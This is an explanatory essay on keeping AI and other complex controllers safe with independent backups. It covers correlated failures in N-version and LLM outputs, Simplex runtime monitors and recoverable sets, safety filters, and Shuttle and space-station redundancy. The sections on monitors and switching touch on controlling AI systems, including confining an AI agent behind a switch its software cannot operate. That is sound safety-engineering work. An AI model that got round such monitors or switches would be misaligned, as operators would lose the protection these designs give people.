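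Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same case about 127 times, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) on the software-engineering blog Shape of Code. This actually happened 1,255 times, including twice when eight programs failed at once.

The programmers seem to have made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem. For example, four of them assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles gives the same result as comparing the angles, which is not always true once a computer rounds the numbers. Programmers at different universities made the same mistakes, so a shared teacher doesn't explain them.

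Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of the method, and some of his former students objected that the programming had been casual and the testing inadequate, and that their own experiment had found few identical faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the critics' experiments with known failure rates. They added that different faults can cause failures on the same input, and that they could find no evidence that the critics had tested for independence. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics later tested 20 other programs for independence and also rejected it. Those programs were written by a method close to the one the critics favoured, so the result answers the complaint about casual programming.

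In Knight and Leveson's experiment, combining separate versions of a program still prevented most failures. According to their reply, the average program failed about 700 times in a million cases, while the average group of three, deciding by majority vote, failed about 40 times. Judging from their failure counts, the average group would have failed only about once if the programs had failed independently. The groups therefore failed some 40 times as often as a designer who assumed independence would have expected.

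AI coding agents have since made extra versions cheap to produce. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by various agents in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Many had made the same geometrical error, using the circle that passes through three points where the specification required the smallest circle that encloses them. Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of the possible groups of three never failed.

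However, the groups that did fail averaged about 416 failures each. None failed more than 419 times, although the worst single program had failed 10,469 times. Voting had removed the mistakes found in only one program but had almost no effect on the shared one.

In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, a NASA paper, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't justify an assumption of independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems require, because the tests would have to run for too long. A designer therefore can't show by measurement that β is negligible for a particular pair of programs at those rates. A claim that an AI and its backup will fail together only once in a million years relies on an argument about the design, and that argument should name the causes of joint failure that the design has removed.

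### Do separately trained models fail together?

A plant that can stop safely may use two programs only to detect errors. Knight and Leveson describe a railway system around Gothenburg in which two programs set the signals, and the lights turn red if the results differ. The tank's operators might likewise compare its AI with a second model from another company and shut the valve when the outputs differ. This fails when both models make the same mistake, because their outputs then match.

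Large language models make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to some 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. For another set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company tended to make more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Buying the two best models from different companies may therefore provide less diversity than expected.

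*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found still closer agreement. When models answered a question wrongly, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of questions. Correlated errors may not explain the whole shortfall, since weaker models also had a vote.

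A model's confidence doesn't reliably reveal these shared errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested four models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 46 difficult science questions. All four were wrong on 6 of the questions, and the shared wrong answers tended to be confident. The sample is small, though, and one comparison, based on only 12 shared errors, was not statistically significant.

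None of this gives a value of β for two learned controllers in a plant, because answering exam questions is a very different task from controlling a plant. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) proposes measures for groups of models that recognise objects in images, which is closer to what a vehicle needs. Still, there is reason to expect learned controllers to share failures. If two companies train controllers for the tank on the same simulator, and the simulator leaves out the two minutes that the valve takes to close, both controllers will learn to close the valve too late.

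A second learned model can therefore be useful as an extra check, but it is a poor choice for the backup. The tank's backup only has to close a valve when the water gets too high. It doesn't have to forecast demand, which is difficult, so it avoids most of the mistakes that two forecasting models might share. Engineers in process safety have long assumed that any controller can be wrong, and Koelemij, writing from that field, similarly argues that an autonomous system should never both optimise a process and protect it.

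### Backups that are switched off or broken

A well-separated backup gives no protection if someone has disabled it. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe was a Volvo with its own automatic emergency braking, which did not depend on Uber's software. According to the NTSB's report, this braking was inactive whenever Uber's software was driving, to prevent the two systems from conflicting. That left the inattentive driver as the main defence against the software's errors.

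The conflict was a real engineering problem, since two systems that brake and steer independently can make a car behave unpredictably. But engineers can often settle such conflicts with a priority rule. For example, if the tank's AI commands the valve to open to 60% and the backup commands 0%, the smaller opening takes priority. Choosing a rule for a car is harder, because needless hard braking can cause a rear-end collision. If the engineers can't find a workable rule, they should count the backup as absent in their safety calculations and replace the protection it gave.

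A backup can also break without anyone noticing, because it does nothing visible while the AI works well. Suppose the tank's backup fails once in ten years on average. If technicians test it once a year, a failure will go unnoticed for six months on average, so the backup is out of order about 5% of the time. Monthly tests reduce this to about 0.4%.

Even a system with three channels can be worse than a single one if nobody repairs it. Consider three identical controllers that decide by majority vote, each with a mean life of ten years and a constant failure rate. With three running, the first failure comes after an average of 10/3 years. The remaining two must both work to form a majority, and the next failure comes after another 10/2 years. The mean life of the group is

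10/3 + 10/2 = 8⅓ years,

which is 5/6 of the life of one controller. The group is still the better choice for a short mission. Over one year it has about a 2.5% chance of failing, against 9.5% for one controller. Its advantage disappears after about seven years without repair.

GE's *Mark VIe System Manual*, for an industrial control system that can use three voting controllers, also warns against running on after a failure until the backup fails too. It assumes a typical repair time of four hours. With four-hour repairs, the calculation for the three controllers above gives a mean life of over 36,000 years. No real installation would last that long, since even a β of 0.01 reduces the figure to about 1,000 years. Once repairs are quick, shared causes account for nearly all of the remaining risk.

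### Complexity and false trips

A second system adds parts, wiring and software, any of which can fail. Knight and Leveson note that redundancy can reduce a system's reliability for this reason. A faulty backup can also take control when nothing is wrong. After enough of these false trips, operators may disable the backup and lose the protection they paid for.

Voting can reduce false trips if the sensors are reasonably independent. Suppose each of the backup's level sensors has a 1% chance per year of wrongly reading high. If there are two sensors and either can close the valve, the chance of a false trip is about 2% a year. If there are three and two must agree, it falls to about 0.03%, even if nobody repairs the first faulty sensor that year. The three sensors can also still close the valve when the level is high if one of them has stuck low. But if β is 0.1, faults with a shared cause,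 such as a technician calibrating all three sensors with the same faulty gauge, would add about 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a false trip, which is more than the 0.03% from independent faults.

The objection is strongest when the backup has to do everything the main system does. A second flight-planning system with its own software would have been another large program to write, test and update for years, so NATS's concern about the cost was reasonable. A backup for an AI controller can usually be much smaller because it doesn't have to match the AI's performance. The tank's one rule fits in a few lines of code, or in a relay with no code. The engineers can build it separately for little money and test it thoroughly, and it adds few parts that could cause a false trip.

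## How can a simple controller keep a complex one safe?

The tank's backup has one rule and can't forecast demand, so it would be a poor replacement for the AI in daily operation. But it can prevent any overflow the AI might cause if it takes over while there is still time to close the valve. Engineers can calculate the latest safe moment for the takeover from the physics of the tank, without knowing how the AI chooses its commands.

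### The Simplex architecture

In the 1990s the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues turned this idea into a general design named Simplex. They wanted to test new, complex controllers on safety-critical equipment without endangering it. The main controller in a Simplex system performs well, but nobody has proved it safe. A simpler backup controller runs beside it, and engineers have verified this backup, meaning that they have shown mathematically that it keeps the plant within its limits. A monitor, also verified, applies a switching rule at every control step to decide which controller's command reaches the actuators.

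The proof covers only the backup and the monitor. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) note in their tutorial on these designs, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, that engineers therefore don't have to repeat the proof when they change the main controller. This is a large advantage with a learned model, which they may retrain many times. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller. An AI that fails every day will leave the plant running on its backup most of the time.

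The main controller can also be a person. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning his F-16 fighter at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. As Hobbs and colleagues recount, an automatic system then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system, which involved no AI, responded to where the aircraft was heading and needed no information about why the pilot wasn't correcting it. A backup for an AI can work the same way.

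### The recoverable set

A plant can still be within its safety limits when it is too late to prevent a violation. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car that is two feet from a wall and traveling at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit the wall yet, but no brakes could stop it in time. The monitor therefore has to check the plant against a stricter boundary, the edge of the *recoverable set*, which contains the plant conditions from which the backup controller can still prevent a violation. The size of this set depends on the backup, so a car with better brakes has a larger one.

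Under the switching rule, the backup takes over before the main controller's next command could move the plant outside this set. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues, 2017) describes a common way to apply the rule. The monitor calculates what would happen if the main controller ran the plant for one more interval and the backup then took over. If the plant could break a limit before or after that handover, the backup takes over immediately.

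Suppose the plant is inside the recoverable set. If the AI's next command would keep it there, the monitor lets the command through, and the same reasoning applies at the next check. If the command might take the plant outside the set, the backup takes over while it can still keep the plant safe. The plant therefore stays within its limits whatever the AI commands.

### The tank's switching limit

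The example tank fills slowly, so the calculation is clearer for a much narrower tank with the same 10 m limit. Its level rises 0.05 m a second when the valve is fully open and nobody is drawing water. The backup takes 20 seconds to close the valve at a steady rate. The monitor checks the level every 2 seconds, and its sensor may be wrong by up to 0.1 m.

Water keeps entering while the valve closes. Because it closes steadily, the average inflow during those 20 seconds is half the full flow, so the level rises by

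½ × 0.05 × 20 = 0.5 m.

The level may also rise 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 m between one check and the next. The latest safe reading for a switch is therefore

10 − 0.5 (closing) − 0.1 (between checks) − 0.1 (sensor error) = 9.3 m.

Suppose wear slows the valve, so that it takes 60 seconds to close. The water rises 1.5 m in that time, so the monitor's switching level has to drop to 8.3 m. If nobody measures the closing time and the monitor still switches at 9.3 m, the water could reach the equivalent of 11 m, a metre above the 10 m limit, even though the backup works as designed. Only the float switch and its separate valve could then prevent a flood. The software hasn't changed since the engineers verified it, but their proof assumed that the valve closes in 20 seconds. Someone has to time the valve regularly and, when it slows down, either repair it or lower the switching level.

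The original, wider tank can better tolerate a slower valve. Its level rises 0.2 m a minute, its valve takes two minutes to close, and its monitor checks once a minute. With the same sensor, the limit is 9.5 m. If the valve became three times slower, the limit would drop only to 9.1 m, so a 9 m trigger would still be early enough.

A single number like 9.3 m assumes the worst case, a fully open valve. The recoverable set really depends on two quantities, the level *h* and the valve opening *v*, which runs from 0 (shut) to 1 (fully open). In the narrow tank, a valve at opening *v* takes 20*v* seconds to close and lets in another 0.5*v*² metres of water, so the tank is recoverable when

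h + 0.5v² ≤ 10.

When the valve is half open, closing it adds only 0.125 m to the tank level. If the AI's command would keep the valve half open, the monitor can leave the AI in control until the level reaches about 9.7 m, which allows for the sensor and the time between checks. This gives the AI another 0.4 m of usable tank, but the monitor now needs a reliable reading of the valve's position and slightly more logic, which must be verified.

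These limits only prevent overflow. For a tank that supplies a hospital, the engineers also have to work out a limit near the bottom at which the backup reopens the valve.

### Putting the AI and the backup on one computer

Most plants have more than two quantities to track, and engineers can rarely work out the exact recoverable set. They often settle for an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) that fits inside it. If *x* is the list of the plant's deviations from its target condition, the monitor computes a single score

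xᵀPx,

where the matrix *P* holds constants calculated from the equations of the plant and its backup. The score behaves like energy in a system with friction, in that it always falls while the backup is in control. A plant whose score is below 1 therefore stays inside the ellipsoid under the backup, and the monitor only has to switch before the score reaches 1. Abdi and colleagues mention an automated landing system for the F-16 as one of the more complicated designs built on this method.

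Nesti and colleagues used the same score in the pendulum experiment on their single-chip design. A neural network with 769 parameters kept the pendulum upright, and the monitor ran every 2 milliseconds. After a strong push, the network's response moved the pendulum towards a fall. The monitor switched to a conventional backup controller, which steadied the pendulum before the network resumed control. To test the ellipsoid, the researchers varied the constants in their simulated pendulum by 5% and searched along the boundary for conditions from which the backup would fail, but found none.

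The safe half of the chip ran the monitor and the backup. It also read the sensors, passed the readings to the network and collected the network's output. In 10,000 measurements, this exchange took at most 3.98 milliseconds, just within the 4-millisecond control period. If the output came late, the monitor would detect that no new command had arrived.

The second experiment used a small rover that drove itself along a 20 m corridor. The researchers marked out zones by distance to the nearest obstacle instead of calculating a recoverable set, and measured the rover's braking to set the speed allowed in each zone. The safe half cut the network's speed command to 1.5 m/s in the outer zone and 1 m/s in the next. In the innermost zone, it stopped the rover until a person acknowledged the stop. In a test at close to the rover's top speed of about 3 m/s, the safe half stopped it before it hit the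 obstacle ahead. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the safe half issued a stop command within 100 milliseconds, the time between two sensor scans.

To imitate a cyber-attack, the researchers then doubled the network's speed commands, to a maximum of 2 m/s. The rover weaved along the corridor, and the zones slowed it several times, but it reached the end without a collision. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the zones at the rover's sides were not designed for that speed. The researchers had kept them small to avoid constant stops in the two-metre-wide corridor, and justified this partly by the network's inability to command more than 1 m/s in normal operation.

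The safe half of the rover's computer was also not very simple. It ran a reduced version of Linux and a large robotics software package, used two of the four processor cores, and sometimes behaved unexpectedly during development. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge the added complexity. Three of them have ties to the company that makes the isolation software. The pendulum's safe half, which needed only one core and a small real-time operating system, is closer to something engineers could verify.

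### Correcting commands instead of switching

The rover's speed caps left the network in control and changed only the part of its command that was dangerous. A *safety filter* does this systematically. At each step it looks for the permitted command closest to the one the AI asked for. A common method defines a margin *b*, the distance left to a limit, and requires that

db/dt ≥ −α · b,

where α is a constant. The margin may shrink, but only in proportion to what is left of it, so the plant slows down as it approaches the limit.

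For the narrow tank, let *b* be 9.8 − *h*, which leaves 0.2 m for the sensor error and the time between checks. The level rises at 0.05*v* metres a second. If α is 0.05 per second, which suits a valve that closes in 20 seconds, the condition becomes

v ≤ 9.8 − h.

The filter lets the valve open to at most 80% at 9 m and 30% at 9.5 m. At 9.5 m, it passes a 20% command from the AI unchanged but reduces a 100% command to 30%. The AI keeps control of the tank throughout and can hold the level above 9.3 m, where a fixed switching limit would have removed it from control. However, the filter starts to restrict the valve at 8.8 m, half a metre below that limit.

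The filter depends just as much on maintenance. It starts to close the valve when the water reaches 8.8 m. If the valve is worn and takes 60 seconds to close, another 1.5 m of water flows in and the level reaches 10.3 m.

In more complicated plants, the filter has to solve an optimisation problem at every control step. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) lists several difficulties with this. The calculation may not finish in time, and it may have no solution if limits conflict. Near the edge of the safe region, small fluctuations can also turn the correction on and off rapidly, which wears out the actuators. A third approach gradually blends the two controllers' commands, but it can do worse than either controller alone. For example, if the AI steers left around a post and the backup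 steers right, averaging their commands sends the vehicle straight into the post.

A filter also needs a command to correct, so the plant still needs a backup for when the AI crashes. A filter's corrections can hide the fact that the AI is failing, so operators should log how often the filter intervenes and how much it changes the commands.

### Checking each plan instead of proving the backup safe

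Some systems have no backup controller simple enough to verify. For example, aircraft on crossing paths need a coordinated manoeuvre, and the best methods for finding one are as hard to prove safe as the main controller. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that allows both controllers to be unverified and checks their plans while the system is running.

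At each step, the main controller proposes one command. The backup controller extends it into a full plan that should end in a state that stays safe indefinitely, such as a car stopped at the roadside or aircraft flying in circles that don't cross. The monitor simulates the plan. If the plan is safe to the end, the monitor stores it and carries out its first command. If the plan is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the monitor discards it and continues with the plan it stored earlier. As long as the system starts with a checked plan, it always has one to follow, even if both controllers produce faulty commands.

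Mehmood and colleagues tried this in two simulations. In the first, 12 robots crossed a circle at the same time and had to stay at least 1.7 units apart. The monitor rejected the proposed plan 10 times. All the robots reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units.

In the second, F-16s flew towards each other across a circle about 13 to 17 miles wide. The main controller simply flew each aircraft straight to the far side. The backup consisted of neural networks that imitate ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, so here the learned component was the backup. The researchers had adapted the networks from encounters between two aircraft to larger groups, and required a separation of 1,500 feet:

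| Aircraft | Closest approach with the networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but sent all the aircraft on a long detour. The plan checks allowed much straighter paths because they intervened only when a plan would have broken the 1,500-foot rule. With 15 aircraft, the group flew in a pattern resembling a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

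A margin of half a foot is meaningful only in a simulation, where the monitor predicts the aircraft's motion with the same equations that the simulation uses to move them. Real F-16s would deviate from the model by far more. The monitor can allow for this by computing all the positions that an aircraft might reach, which took about 2 milliseconds in a case with seven robots. The F-16 model needs much more computation. On a laptop, it ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, so simulating 15 of them in turn would cover only about seven seconds of flight in the two seconds between decisions. That is probably too short for a complete avoidance manoeuvre, so a real system would need faster computers or a simpler model. Slow checks wouldn't make the system unsafe, but they would cause it to keep overriding the main controller.

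The method is unnecessary for a water tank, because the backup is easy to verify. It makes more sense for vehicles and robots, where a safe way out depends on what is nearby.

### Restarting before the plant notices

The original Simplex design protects the plant from errors in the main controller, but not from a crash of the operating system that all three parts run on. Abdi and colleagues deal with this by restarting the whole computer and loading a clean copy of the software from memory that nothing can alter during operation. Many small control computers can do this very quickly. If the safety controller is running again before its next command is due, the restart does not disturb the plant.

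Running the safety controller first in each control step also helps. It leaves its command waiting for the actuator. The main controller runs next, and the monitor replaces the waiting command with the main controller's if that command is safe. If the main controller or the monitor crashes, a safe command is already in place. If the safety controller doesn't finish on time, a hardware watchdog restarts the machine.

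The time allowed for a restart has to include the time needed to redo the work it interrupts. Abdi and colleagues give an example with three tasks that need 1, 2 and 4 units of time and repeat every 3, 8 and 22 units. Without a fault, all three finish on time. If a restart comes just before time 10, all three have to begin again, and the longest misses its deadline at 22, even though the restart itself takes no time in this example.

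Suppose the narrow tank's computer needs 30 seconds to restart and the valve stays fully open meanwhile. The level rises another 1.5 m, so the switching limit drops from 9.3 m to 7.8 m. In the wide tank, the same restart would lower the limit by only 0.1 m. A large AI model may take minutes to load, but that doesn't affect safety, because only the small safety controller has to restart in time.

The method assumes that faults make the verified software stop producing output rather than give wrong answers. It also assumes that faults don't alter the sensor readings or come in quick succession. The last assumption is easy to break. When NATS engineers restarted their flight-planning system in 2023, the same flight plan was still waiting to be processed, and it shut the system down again.

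### Using several backups

A backup that can recover from large errors may be slow, while a faster one may work only close to the target. Jäger and colleagues combined two such backups on a wheeled delivery robot that had to stay within 1 m of its path. The slower backup drove at 1 m/s and could recover from a wider range of positions and headings than the other, which drove at 1.5 m/s. The researchers found the pair by analysing 24 candidates in advance, which took about 100 minutes of computing per candidate.

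They also made the recoverable set depend on the road ahead. A robot that has drifted to the left may recover on a left-hand bend but not on a right-hand one, so a single set that is valid for every bend has to be small. Their monitor estimates how sharply the path will curve over the next few seconds and uses the larger set that is valid for those curves.

In 1,000 simulated runs for each arrangement, the researchers reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds. With both backups available, the monitor let the robot stray 0.44 m on average before taking over, compared with 0.41 m and 0.39 m for the single backups. Recovery took 2.5 seconds on average, compared with 2.8 and 2.3 seconds. These gains are modest given that they require a second backup and extra switching logic.

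In a plant with several AI controllers, switching one to its backup can undermine another. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) describes a rover with one controller that chooses destinations and another that steers. When the battery runs low, the first controller's backup sends the rover back to the last charging station. This is only safe if the return trip uses no more energy than the outward one. The steering backup guarantees that, but the advanced steering controller doesn't, so both controllers have to switch to their backups together. Checking every combination quickly becomes impractical, since ten controllers with one backup each have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Phan and colleagues instead state the conditions each controller needs the others to meet, and prove that the backups meet them.

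### When the model of the plant is wrong

The delivery robot also shows how far a mathematical guarantee can be from the behaviour of a real machine. In the simulation that used the same equations as the proof, looking one control step (0.05 seconds) ahead kept the robot within 1 m of its path in every run. The researchers then tried longer predictions in a more realistic simulation with slipping wheels, and on the physical robot:

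| How far ahead the monitor looked | Worst deviation in the realistic simulation | Worst deviation of the physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step (0.05 s) | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 5 steps (0.25 s) | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 10 steps (0.5 s) | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 15 steps (0.75 s) | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

The simulations used a circular path and one backup at a time, while the physical robot also drove sharper curves and used both backups together. With a setting of ten steps, each backup alone kept the physical robot within 1 m of its path, but the robot exceeded that limit three times when it used both. Only the 15-step setting kept it within the limit in every arrangement. The robot later drove an urban test track under a neural network's control with a setting of 12 steps, and stayed within 0.41 m of its path in all three runs.

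So the monitor had to look 15 times further ahead than the proof required, and the researchers found that number by trial. The proof was still useful because it supplied a design that worked once they had added enough margin. The monitor was also fast, taking 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.1 at worst. But the evidence that the finished robot is safe comes from a few hundred deliberate faults on a test course, and a wet pavement or a heavy parcel might require an even larger margin. Jäger and colleagues suggest including wheel slip and motor delay in the original analysis, which would be a better solution.

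### Wrong readings and wrong rules

Every design described here also depends on its measurements. The 0.1 m allowance in the tank's limit covers sensor inaccuracy but not sensor failure, so the monitor needs a sensor separate from the AI's and a rule to switch when that sensor fails.

The delivery robot's monitor also depends on an estimate, because it has to predict the curve of the path. The researchers fitted a circle to nearby points on the route. Noise caused needless switches when they used few points, but with many points the monitor could underestimate a sharp bend and use a recoverable set that was too large. On the real robot, they used the larger number of points to avoid needless switches, and so accepted some of the more dangerous error.

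This problem will grow if foundation models, which are large models trained for general use, supply such estimates from camera images. Zheng and colleagues propose that a learned component should output "unknown" when its assumptions fail, which could help. The monitor could then use the small recoverable set that is valid for every bend. The robot would lose some performance but would not rely on a guess.

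The switching rule can itself be incomplete. Strictly, a monitor has to predict the plant's condition one step ahead, because a single bad command might push the plant out of the recoverable set. Nesti and colleagues left this prediction out of their pendulum system because the computer had little time to spare. They reasoned that their ellipsoid was much smaller than the true recoverable set, and they never saw a failure caused by the omission. They may well be right about the pendulum, but a plant that could hurt people should include the prediction.

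### Limits that are too cautious

The usual response to all these uncertainties is a wider safety margin, which limits what the AI can do. With 15 steps of prediction, the delivery robot never used the outer third of its permitted space. If the narrow tank's engineers set its limit at 8.3 m in case the valve wears out, the AI loses a metre of storage that it could have filled using cheap electricity. The backup will also take over more often, and needless handovers tempt operators to switch it off.

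Engineers can recover some of this margin with better calculations, as the valve-position formula and the road-dependent recoverable set do. In the narrow tank, a faster valve recovers as much and leaves less to verify. If the valve closes in 5 seconds instead of 20, the water rises only 0.125 m while it shuts, so the fixed switching limit can go up from 9.3 m to almost 9.7 m.

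## How is life support kept running when the main computers fail?

The tank's backup can shut the valve, which is safe for a while. A cabin's air supply can't safely be shut off in the same way, because the people inside keep breathing out carbon dioxide. Life support therefore has to be fail-operational, meaning that it keeps working after a failure. Much of what it controls changes slowly. The gases and temperature in a large cabin change over hours, as does the blood sugar of a person with diabetes. Engineers can often calculate how long an interruption can last before it harms someone, and so whether operators have time to repair the main controller or need a backup immediately. A ventilator is an exception, because its patient may have only minutes if it stops.

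### How long the air lasts

Engineers usually assume that an adult breathes out about 1 kg of carbon dioxide a day. At room temperature and sea-level pressure, this takes up about 0.56 m³, or 0.023 m³ an hour. If the equipment that removes it stops while fans keep the air well mixed, the time until the gas reaches a given limit is

t = V × (c₁ − c₀) / (0.023 × n)

where *V* is the volume of air in cubic metres, *c₀* and *c₁* are the starting and limiting concentrations, and *n* is the number of people. Suppose four people share 100 m³ of air that starts at 0.3% carbon dioxide. At about 2%, many people get headaches and breathe harder. US workplace safety authorities class 4% as immediately dangerous. The crew would reach 4% after

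100 × (0.04 − 0.003) / (0.023 × 4) ≈ 40 hours.

| Air volume, with four people | Time to reach 2% | Time to reach 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m³ (a small capsule) | 1.8 hours | 4 hours |
| 100 m³ (a large cabin) | 18 hours | 40 hours |
| 400 m³ (a small station) | 3 days | 6.7 days |

Oxygen falls at a similar pace, but the same crew would take nearly two days to lower it from 21% to 16% in the 100 m³ cabin. Carbon dioxide therefore usually becomes dangerous first.

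These times apply only if the fans keep running. In weightlessness warm breath doesn't rise, so exhaled carbon dioxide can collect around a sleeping person's face long before the cabin's average level is alarming. The fans may therefore need a backup within minutes, even if the equipment that cleans the air can wait until the next day. A 30-second computer restart would hardly matter in any of the cases in the table, but a three-day repair would come too late for the capsule and the large cabin.

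### The Space Shuttle's backup computer

A crew that loses flight control has far less time to respond than one that loses its air supply, and spacecraft designers have worked hardest on backups for flying. In a conventional aircraft, cables and mechanical linkages connect the pilot's controls to the equipment that moves the control surfaces. *Computers in Spaceflight* (Tomayko, 1988) explains that the Space Shuttle had a fully digital system instead, so its pilots could not steer unless a computer was working.

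During launch and re-entry, four of the Space Shuttle's computers ran identical copies of the main flight software. The group could operate normally after one computer failed and remain safe after a second failure. The designers initially included no other backup. According to NASA's *Space Shuttle Avionics System*, they reconsidered because a software error could affect all four computers at once, and because the main system was complex, with closely coupled computers running in step. Identical learned models would also be vulnerable to a shared error, although none of the Shuttle software described here involved AI.

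The solution was a fifth computer with different software from a different company. NASA gave the contract to Rockwell, which was also building the Shuttle. An early version, written for landing tests, took up about 12,000 words of computer memory, of which the flight controls needed about 6,000. Later versions also had to handle launch and orbit.

The Space Shuttle's backup software left out most of what the main software did. According to the National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993), the backup could complete a launch or re-entry safely, keep the vehicle under control in orbit, and manage the onboard systems during launch and re-entry. It did not need to run experiments or handle cargo, because a crew can survive without either.

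Leaving these out also made the backup smaller. The main software was too big for one computer's memory, so the computers loaded it in parts as the mission went from one phase to the next. The backup fitted into a single memory load, according to NASA's *Data Processing*, so nobody would have to load another part during an emergency.

The fifth computer managed the onboard systems during launch and re-entry because the other four were needed to fly the vehicle. This regular use probably made a fault less likely to go unnoticed than in an idle backup. The fifth computer also followed the main computers' data to keep track of the vehicle's condition. It could then take control when the crew pressed a button, according to a NASA description quoted by Chris Johnson, a computer scientist in Glasgow.

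Having the backup follow the main computers was a compromise. The tank's backup needs only one fresh reading, but a spacecraft's backup also needs earlier measurements to work out the craft's position. However, the more data it takes from the main computers, the more likely it is to copy an error.

The handover relied on hardware. The *DPS Familiarization 2102 Workbook*, a training manual for the Shuttle's computers, explains that each computer had an output switch with three positions. NORMAL allowed the computer to send commands to the flight controls, and TERMINATE blocked them. BACKUP identified the computer that would take control when the crew pressed the button. In orbit, the crew set the computer that managed onboard systems to TERMINATE because it did not need to move the flight controls. An AI agent could be confined in the same way, by a switch that its software cannot operate.

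The Shuttle's crew decided when to switch to the backup, whereas a Simplex system leaves that decision to an automatic monitor. Relying on the crew avoided needless automatic handovers, but it required pilots to recognise a software failure and press a button within seconds, during the busiest minutes of the flight.

Switching back to the main computers would have been much harder than switching to the backup. The crew would have had to reload the software, resynchronize the four machines and give them an accurate position and speed. They might have managed this in a stable orbit, but hardly during launch or re-entry, and the reloaded software could still have contained the error that caused the failure. The backup therefore had to be able to finish the phase of flight in which it took over. No crew ever had to engage it in flight, so the Shuttle's 135 missions don't show how well the handover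 would have worked in a real emergency.

### The space station failure of June 2007

On 13 June 2007, all six of the redundant computers that ran the International Space Station's Russian segment went offline. They worked in two groups of three and ran conventional software without AI. The Los Angeles Times (2007) quoted the cosmonaut Oleg Kotov as saying that the whole set had never crashed at once before.

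The computers helped control the station's orientation. They also ran equipment that supplied oxygen and removed carbon dioxide, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Troubles of an old space station*. The segment's air and water production equipment shut down. Route Fifty's *NASA helps review space station failure* (2007) reported that NASA said the crew's air and water were in no immediate danger.

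Keeping the station correctly oriented was more urgent. If it drifted out of position, its solar panels would no longer face the sun, and all its systems would eventually lose power. Gyroscopes in the American part of the station held it steady with help from the thrusters of the Space Shuttle Atlantis, which had docked three days before the failure. The station needed both because gyroscopes can absorb only a limited amount of turning force before thrusters have to relieve them.

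This backup was well separated from the failed computers because it used different equipment in a different spacecraft. But Atlantis was there by chance and was due to leave on 19 June. SpaceNews reported that by 15 June engineers were working out how to hold the station's position after it left, possibly with the rockets of docked Russian spacecraft.

#### The wrong diagnosis and the right bypass

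Astronauts had installed a new American solar array that week, and Russian engineers suspected that it was sending irregular power to the computers. To test this, the crew disconnected the Russian segment from the American supply. Harwood (2007) reported on 15 June, in *Computers shut down again for more troubleshooting*, that the computers still didn't start properly. Three days later, the head of the Russian space agency was still publicly blaming a surge from the array, according to James Oberg, a former NASA mission controller.

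Meanwhile, the crew had found a way round the fault. According to Oberg's *Space Station* (IEEE Spectrum, 2007), which draws on internal NASA reports, engineers thought electrical noise was producing false commands inside a power-monitoring device. The crew used jumper cables to bypass that device on two of the three computers in each group, and those computers restarted. On 16 June, the European Space Agency, which had supplied the computers, reported in *International Space Station* (2007) that there was relief on board. The computers seemed to be working normally by the time Atlantis left.

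Nobody knew yet why the bypass had worked. In July, NASA's deputy station manager told reporters that engineers had found something abnormal in some cables and a corroded electronics box, and SpaceNews quoted him as saying they were still checking whether that was the only problem. The crew spent weeks taking equipment apart. Electronic probes didn't find the fault, but the cosmonauts saw and felt that the connector pins from the power-monitoring device were wet and corroded.

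The device was supposed to protect the computers by sending a "power off" command to all the redundant units if the power supply became dangerous. Corrosion short-circuited the line that carried this command, which falsely told every unit to switch off. For this fault, the beta factor, the share of failures with a common cause, was effectively 1, so another identical computer on the same line would have shut down too.

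The moisture came from a malfunctioning dehumidifier nearby. It kept switching on and off, which released bursts of water vapour, and it blew cold air that sometimes chilled the cables enough for water to condense on them. A fault in the air-handling equipment had therefore disabled the computers that ran other parts of life support. Engineers can easily miss this kind of connection when they draw the two systems as separate boxes on a diagram.

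#### Restarting before anyone understands the fault

The bypass disconnected a protective device, which left the computers exposed to any real power surge. The power supply was steady by then, so the crew judged this risk smaller than that of leaving the computers down. A team that has to restart a plant before it finds the fault may face a similar choice. It should record which protection it has removed and arrange to restore it.

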